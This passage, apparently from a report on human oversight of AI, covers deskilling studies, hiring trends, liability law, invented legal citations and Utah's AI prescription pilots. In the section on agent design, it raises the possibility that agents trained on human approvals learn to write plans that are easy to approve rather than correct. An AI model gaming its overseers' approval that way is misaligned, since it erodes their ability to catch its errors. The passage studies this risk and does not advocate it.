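The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

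| Period | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Differences in patients' age and sex didn't explain the drop.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. In earlier randomised trials, such AI systems raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, but here doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before it was introduced. They may have become less careful on all days, with the AI only partly making up for it. Or the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations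 rose from 795 to 1,382.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) calls such differences between patients a major concern and notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths. If doctors hurried because they had more patients, detection could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget what someone has practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a problem of attention.

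*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens once doctors stop using AI. The researchers measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
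|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill, with a drop of about 5 percentage points. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

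The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. That would support regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

But almost half of the Polish colonoscopies after AI was introduced were done without it, and this did not prevent the drop. If AI was the cause, alternating days may be a poor form of practice, and a longer period without AI might work better. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

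### Learning a skill with AI help

The Polish doctors had learned their skills before AI arrived. The best experiment on people who are still learning comes from Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code) called Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then quizzed them on it.

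Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished the programming in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and explain why. Reviewers of AI-written code need this skill. The developers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand how it works, according to The Decoder.

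Because the researchers assigned people at random, the experiment shows that AI help caused the lower scores. It covered one short exercise, so it can't show whether the gap would last. It also didn't test whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. InfoQ (2026) quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who similarly argued that the study measures how people learn something new, not general programming ability.

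How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people who were worse at puzzles may have asked for more help, so that last result is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would give. AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues concluded that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

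An employer can't tell these outcomes apart by looking at work done with AI. Two trainees may hand in equally good letters even if only one could have written theirs alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and linked them to competitions that ban AI. The results suggest that people who use AI alongside practice get through the qualifying rounds for these competitions, while those who use it instead of practice don't. An office could likewise test trainees occasionally without AI before letting them approve letters.

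It is too early to say that AI is making workers in general less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to measure. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only in small groups. Usage records cover far more people but don't show what they can do without AI.

### Fewer juniors to become reviewers

Many reviewers learned to recognise mistakes by doing simpler versions of the work they now check. A clerk who has spent two years writing routine letters knows which tariffs confuse people and which meter readings look wrong. AI tends to take over this routine work first, because it is easier to specify and mistakes in it do less harm.

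At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, TechRadar reports. According to Business Today, the company says this is because engineers now give AI most entry-level and routine development. The number of junior employees may still have grown. If the technical staff had doubled from 100 people to 200, for example, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 28. A fast-growing company that has become famous can also attract more experienced applicants than before, which could lower the junior share regardless of AI.

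AI may also reduce what the remaining juniors learn from their colleagues. In an earlier Anthropic study of its staff, described in Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, one engineer said that junior people came with questions less often because they asked AI first.

Evidence from outside the company is mixed. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with AI replacing entry-level work, but a general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young people most, because firms often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI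 is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Both explanations are probably partly right, and it isn't yet clear how much of the decline AI explains.

If firms do hire fewer juniors, the shortage of reviewers will appear years later. Suppose an office has 20 senior reviewers, one retires each year, and a replacement takes five years to train. The office then cuts junior hiring by two-thirds, which is what the fall from 27% to 9% would mean if total hiring stayed the same. It will still have 20 reviewers after five years, but from then on it will gain only one every three years. Fifteen years after the cut, it will have about 13.

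The office may not need 20 by then, if AI has become reliable enough. If it does need them, it could hire experienced people from another firm, unless every firm has stopped training juniors. Each firm has a reason to leave the training to others, because a rival may hire the people it paid to train.

Simulated cases could replace some of the lost experience. If one letter in 1,000 contains an error, a trainee who checks 50 letters a day needs about 200 working days to see ten errors. A trainer could put ten errors into 50 practice letters and explain each one the same afternoon. AI also makes such cases easier to write. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, used AI-written cases to study automation bias in radiologists in training. Those with more training were much less susceptible, but the study had only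 about 20 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Practice cases contain only mistakes that a trainer has thought of, so they can't fully replace real work. An office that wants reviewers in ten years should probably also keep some routine letters for juniors to write themselves, even if AI would write them more cheaply.

### Whether agent design makes oversight worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that the way companies currently build and deploy AI agents damages human oversight, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say the user must pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces more information than anyone can follow. The interface requires approval without helping the user judge what they are approving. As people get less practice and become more tired, they approve more carelessly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success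 and train on them, future agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

There is good evidence that people check less well while working with AI. Wrong advice misleads trained doctors, and the companies themselves describe approval fatigue. The evidence for lasting damage is much weaker. The two colonoscopy studies disagree, and Shen and Tamkin tested people learning something new. Another study, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and these studies don't establish that it happens.

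Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it more often than beginners do, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply lose interest. However, many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people can't do it. They also respond to the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but say that tools can't fully prevent the fatigue of long sessions or make up for a reviewer whose abilities don't match how the system works, so employers also have to change how they organise the work. For example,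 they recommend that the reviewer should not be the person who benefits from an approval. In the electricity office, this would mean that a clerk with a target for closed cases should not approve the AI's refunds.

Design probably explains less of the decline than the paper suggests. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, whatever the interface looks like, so some of the decline comes from agents becoming more reliable. The total number of errors that reach customers can still fall even if reviewers catch a smaller share.

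A fair test would randomly assign reviewers to an agent with the usual approval prompts or to one that asks for approval only on a few important actions. Both groups would receive the same planted errors for several months and then do some of the work without AI. If only the first group got worse at catching errors, the design of the approval prompts would be to blame. If both did, their work without AI would help show whether they had lost skill or only stopped paying attention.

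## Who is answerable for work that a person and an AI share

A clerk who checks an AI's letters carefully may still catch only a small share of its rare errors. When one of those errors reaches a customer, somebody has to correct it and pay for it, and the clerk who approved the letter is the easiest person to blame.

### Cause, prevention and answerability

Who caused an error, who could have prevented it, and who must answer for it are separate questions. Suppose the electricity office's AI misreads a tariff and wrongly promises a factory a $2,000 refund. The AI caused the error, but the clerk could have prevented it by looking up the tariff, the manager by giving the clerk more time, and the developer by testing the AI on tariff changes. The office must answer to the factory, whichever of them was at fault.

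An AI can cause an error but can't answer for it, because it has no money to pay with and no licence to lose. The cost therefore always falls on a person or an organisation. Making somebody pay can compensate the victim no matter who pays, but it reduces future errors only if the payer could have acted differently.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

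One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. But their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had known for weeks about the blockage that started the accident. Even so, newspapers put most of the blame on the operators.

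In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped at very steep angles, and it restarted whenever a pilot began to correct the stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

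Elish studied a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so the paper can't show how often people are blamed unfairly. It also includes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known.

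Often both the person and the company using the AI are at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Either could have prevented the death, but Uber could have prevented such deaths more reliably and in every car it was testing.

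The writer Cory Doctorow makes a related complaint about everyday jobs. According to *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a critical review of his book, he calls a person who has to assist a machine a "reverse centaur". His examples include a software engineer who has to review more AI-written code than anyone could, and a junior lawyer hired mainly to take the blame for an AI's mistakes.

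A clerk who has to skim 500 letters a day would be answerable for the 83% of errors that skimming misses, despite having no realistic chance of finding them.

If nobody is named as answerable for a letter, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked it. Naming someone gives that person a reason to refuse work that isn't ready. But this works only if they have the authority to refuse. A senior lawyer can delay a filing, hire help or turn down a case, whereas a clerk with a daily quota can do none of these. One practical test is whether the person has ever refused to sign something, and what happened to them when they did.

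### What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one for choosing job applicants, be able to override and stop it, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

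None of this applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, although working conditions also cause it. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer sets the quota of 500 letters. The paper also considers the duty hard to enforce. A clerk can be aware of automation bias and still miss errors. A requirement to measure how many planted errors overseers catch would probably be easier to enforce and more useful.

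Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

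The word "solely" makes the scope of Article 22 depend on what counts as human involvement. Guidance from European data protection authorities calls for meaningful oversight by a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Decisions that a clerk approves without reading therefore still fall under Article 22.

The guidance sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of decisions that reviewers must overrule. A minimum share would be a bad idea, because reviewers of a very accurate system should rarely overrule it.

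The EU's Court of Justice broadened the article's scope in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The agency can therefore be answerable even if the lender's employee formally refuses the loan. The ruling makes it harder for those involved earlier in a process to avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who made the final decision.

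California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. They must consider the patient's medical history and the requesting clinician's recommendation.

The requirement to consider the patient's history matters because a physician can legally count as having made a decision without actually making it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials flagged by software. Cigna disputed this account. Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator would need records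 of the time doctors spent to prove that they had not considered it.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have had to decide many times who answers for an AI's mistakes, because language models sometimes invent legal cases and people cite them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

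| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

The total so far this year is 1,390 cases. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although the database may still be missing some recent decisions. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI. Sanctions may also have made lawyers more careful, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

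Only some of the cases in the database involve lawyers, and fewer record a professional sanction. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases in October. In 885 of them, the person at fault was representing themselves. Lawyers were involved in 587, and 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. The median sum of money, where there was one, was $3,000. Charlotin notes that the database leaves out fake citations that no court has dealt with.

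A leading American ruling is *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs. One brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to real ones. The firm said it had banned AI and told its writers to check their citations, but its lawyers admitted they did not normally check citations themselves.

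The writers could have prevented the error by looking up the cases, and so could the lawyer who signed the brief. The opposing government lawyers did not point out the fake cases either. But the court held that it generally didn't matter whether the errors came from a person or an AI, because lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing". A signature attests that the signer has reviewed the document and is responsible for its accuracy.

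The court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Much of the penalty was for misleading the court, because they had blamed typing errors and one had repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI. By the time the court ruled, the firm had hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief. The threat of discipline led the firm to add this missing check, which supports the argument for having a named person sign the work.

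In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas also held that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance. It fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court had considered making lawyers certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings.

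Some judges consider who had a real chance to prevent the error. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which three lawyers broke the rules of conduct. The judge fined two but spared the third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. In another case, a judge fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise the colleague who had filed invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes such a fine as apparently rare.

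Clients can suffer too. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a lawyer repeatedly filed fake citations, including 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief. The judge entered a default judgment against the client, who lost without a decision on the merits. Months later, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Clients hire lawyers because they can't check citations themselves, so punishing a client does little to prevent more errors.

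Holding the signer answerable works well for invented cases because they are easy to detect. A lawyer who spends two minutes looking up each citation can check 60 in two hours. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer. The Ninth Circuit warned that citing real cases for points they don't support may prove more dangerous than citing invented ones, because the errors are harder to notice. The signer is still answerable for these errors, so a lawyer who uses AI to write a brief still needs to take the time to read the cases.

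### Organisations held to their AI's output

When nobody signs the AI's work, the organisation that publishes it usually has to answer for it. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

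In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. This division of work is sensible because Air Canada could correct its chatbot once, while every customer would have to check it separately. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning follows ordinary principles about careless statements, so other courts could well reach a similar result.

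Buyers can also hold a firm responsible for its AI's output through a contract. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price, about A$440,000, of a report for the Australian government after a reader found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A revised version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The government had paid for professional work, so it didn't need to prove which employee had failed to check the references, or why.

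### Green's critique of required oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 such policies and concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. Agencies then adopt poor systems in the false belief that somebody will catch the mistakes.

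Suppose an agency won't use software that wrongly rejects more than 5% of the people who qualify for a benefit. A company offers it a system that wrongly rejects 10%, but promises that a caseworker will review every rejection. The agency assumes that caseworkers will correct 60% of these errors, which would leave 4%, so it buys a system it would otherwise have turned down. If caseworkers correct only 15% of the errors, the agency will wrongly reject 8.5% of the people who qualify, which is above its limit.

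Green adds that human oversight lets agencies and their suppliers avoid blame. He cites Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the city kept the technology. The detectives probably did work badly, but because the system depends on good detective work, the city should have judged it by how well detectives were likely to work.

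He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green's criticism is that human oversight is rarely the only safeguard. The AI Act, for example, also sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider can't meet its duties just by adding a reviewer. The criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't cover a decision if a human is involved enough in making it.

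Another reply is that people sometimes oversee AI well. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, for example, radiologists were usually right when they dismissed the AI's strongest warnings. But they were specialists working in their own field. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Institutional oversight also can't replace a person who can review individual cases and reverse wrong decisions. A committee that approves a benefits system in January won't notice in June that the system has rejected a widow's claim because of a misspelt name.

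Green's best point is that human oversight should count as a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one practitioner similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". An agency could meet Green's standard by testing, before it buys the system, what share of planted errors its caseworkers catch, and using that figure instead of an assumed 60%.

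### Placing the cost where errors are cheapest to avoid

Economists who study law take a more practical approach to blame. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, argues that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. This often means making the loss fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can avoid it at the lowest cost.

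Suppose the electricity office's AI writes 1,000 letters, 20 of which contain an error that costs $500. If nobody does anything, the errors cost $10,000. There are three ways to reduce them:

- The clerk can check each letter for three minutes, which costs $1,000 in total.
- The office can buy software that compares every letter with its own records, for $2,400.
- The developer can improve the AI. This office's share of the cost is $4,500, and the improvement prevents 90% of the errors.

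The total cost of each option is

total cost = cost of prevention + $10,000 × share of errors that remain

The result depends on the kind of error. In the table, the office's software catches 90% of wrong names, 80% of wrong tariffs and 10% of wrong forecasts.

| Kind of error | Clerk catches | Total cost: clerk checks | Total cost: office buys software | Total cost: developer improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
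| Wrong customer name | 80% | **$3,000** | $3,400 | $5,500 |
| Wrong tariff, slow to look up | 15% | $9,500 | **$4,400** | $5,500 |
| Wrong forecast of electricity use, which no office record reveals | 2% | $10,800 | $11,400 | **$5,500** |

The clerk is the cheapest cost avoider for wrong names, the office for wrong tariffs and the developer for wrong forecasts. The clerk would have to catch more than 66% of tariff errors to be a better choice than the software. If the clerk catches less than 10% of any kind of error, the check costs more than it saves. Threatening the clerk with dismissal over a wrong forecast would therefore cause stress and waste time but prevent almost no errors.

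Making one party pay for every error would also be a mistake. If the developer had to pay for them all, the office would have little reason to correct wrong names, which the clerk can do easily. A better rule would make each party answer for the errors it is best placed to prevent. Courts follow something like this rule when they punish lawyers for citing invented cases, because a lawyer can find nearly all of them with a quick search.

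In practice, the clerk rarely pays the $500. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work, though they can discipline the employee afterwards. Holding the employer liable usually makes sense, because the employer sets the quota, chooses the software and can afford to pay.

Moving the cost from the employer to the developer is harder. The office could demand a contract in which the developer pays for wrong forecasts. A large bank may get such a contract, but a small electricity supplier will probably have to accept standard terms that limit the developer's liability. The developer then has less reason to spend $4,500 to prevent $9,000 of losses.

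A new EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply from 9 December 2026 and should make it easier for people to claim compensation from developers for injuries and damage to property. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a factory that signed an expensive contract because of a wrong forecast.

Applying any of these rules requires evidence about who could have caught the error. The developer knows most about how often the AI fails, but only the office can measure how often its clerks notice the failures. If the office plants errors and finds that its clerks catch 15% of wrong tariffs, it can no longer reasonably say that a particular clerk should have noticed one. An employer may therefore prefer not to measure how many errors its staff catch. Regulators could counter this by treating human review as a safeguard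 only when the employer has tested it.

### When not using AI could be negligent

So far the question has been who answers for an AI's mistakes. As AI becomes more reliable, people may also have to answer for mistakes it would have prevented.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

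Suppose clerks get 30 in 1,000 letters wrong, and an AI would get 10 wrong. If each error costs $500, using the AI would save $10,000, or $10 a letter. If the AI costs less than $10 a letter to introduce and run, an office that refuses to use it fails Hand's test. This assumes that the AI's errors are no more costly than the clerks' and that the office has evidence from its own kind of letters.

A business can be liable for failing to use a technology even if nobody else uses it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had no working radios, missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

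Doctors have more protection, because American courts usually judge them by accepted practice in their profession. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this discourages doctors from following an AI that recommends something unusual. A doctor who follows the recommendation and harms the patient may be liable, but one who rejects good advice and gives the standard treatment is probably not. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they already think, which gives up much of its value.

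The protection weakens once using AI becomes accepted practice. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use AI where it diagnoses better than they do. They worried that this could push doctors out of diagnosis, and suggested changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

Breast screening could plausibly be an early case where a clinic is faulted for not using AI, but the evidence is not yet strong enough. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI support detected more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, but it did not clearly reduce the number diagnosed between screenings. A clinic that uses two radiologists could therefore reasonably defend not using AI. A clinic that uses one radiologist and no AI would have a weaker defence, because the trial's comparison group had two.

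A patient would also have to prove that AI would have made a difference in her case. This is often the hardest part of a negligence case, but a lawyer could have an AI read the stored scan and see whether it marks the cancer. The test would have to use a system that was available at the time. It would also have to include scans of healthy women, to check that the AI doesn't mark everything as cancer.

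Requiring a person to have the last word could also become negligent if that person makes an AI's decisions worse, as a clerk would by always overruling a more accurate AI. An employer who has measured this effect would find it hard to justify changing nothing, unless the law requires a human decision or there are moral reasons for one.

The first duties to use AI will probably concern tools that check a person's work rather than replace the person. Such tools cost little, and the person can ignore a false alarm. Charlotin has already built an automated tool that detects invented references. If a tool like this can check a 60-case brief in a few minutes, a lawyer who files fake citations without using one will struggle to argue that the precaution was too burdensome.

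## Tasks from which human review has been reduced or removed

Some organisations have stopped having a person check each of an AI's decisions, or have agreed on how they will stop. The amount of evidence required beforehand varies widely, as does the role left to people, which ranges from approving a tenth of the work to responding to a machine's requests for help.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

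Since December 2025, people in Utah have been able to renew a prescription for $4 through an AI system made by Doctronic. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system looks up the current prescription. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The system covers about 190 drugs for common conditions. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

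Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but it agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which removes doctors from the process in stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
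| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals, once a month |

At every stage, patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor.

The first stage is a weak test. It includes 250 patients for 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, and even 250 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much better test because the list has at least nine classes.

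The agreement also sets no minimum for how often doctors must agree with the AI before stage two can begin, although it requires Doctronic to report how often they do. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) required only "consistent safety", which leaves the decision to officials' judgement. Before the launch, Doctronic had offered a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. That study covered treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still right.

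Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. At least one of the two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommendations, which is the figure Doctronic quotes. For the other 3%, neither doctor thought renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered.

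Some of the disagreement came from missing information. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors who did not agree wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, requires regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to test results. If it doesn't, its rule for referring difficult cases will miss patients whose only warning sign is an abnormal blood test, unless they mention it themselves.

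Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. After seven months, however, the pilot was still in stage one and doctors had approved everything the AI prescribed, although early headlines had described it as prescribing without doctors.

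By the end of September, the system had received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them. Doctronic reports that no patient was harmed, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

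It is unclear who would pay if a renewal caused harm. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But Doctronic's terms of service deny that there is a doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to arbitration. The state has also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 would expose anyone who controls an AI that acts before a clinician reviews its decision to malpractice claims, as if they were a healthcare provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The draft also defines meaningful review: a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect,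 with enough time and information to judge it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. By that definition, stages two and three of Doctronic's plan include monitoring but no review, except in the cases that go to a doctor.

Utah has approved more pilots that follow the same pattern. Nolla Health's system prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. These batches are smaller than Doctronic's, which is reasonable because the most likely harm is dry skin. Two of the other new companies can't reduce human oversight just by reaching a certain number of patients; they also need written approval from regulators.

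### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms until the person starts to lose their sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. A member of staff at a family doctor's practice photographs both eyes. The system then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

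The evidence came from a trial designed for this one decision. It recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). A specialist reading centre decided who really had more than mild disease, using better images than the AI had.

| | Target set in advance | Result | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
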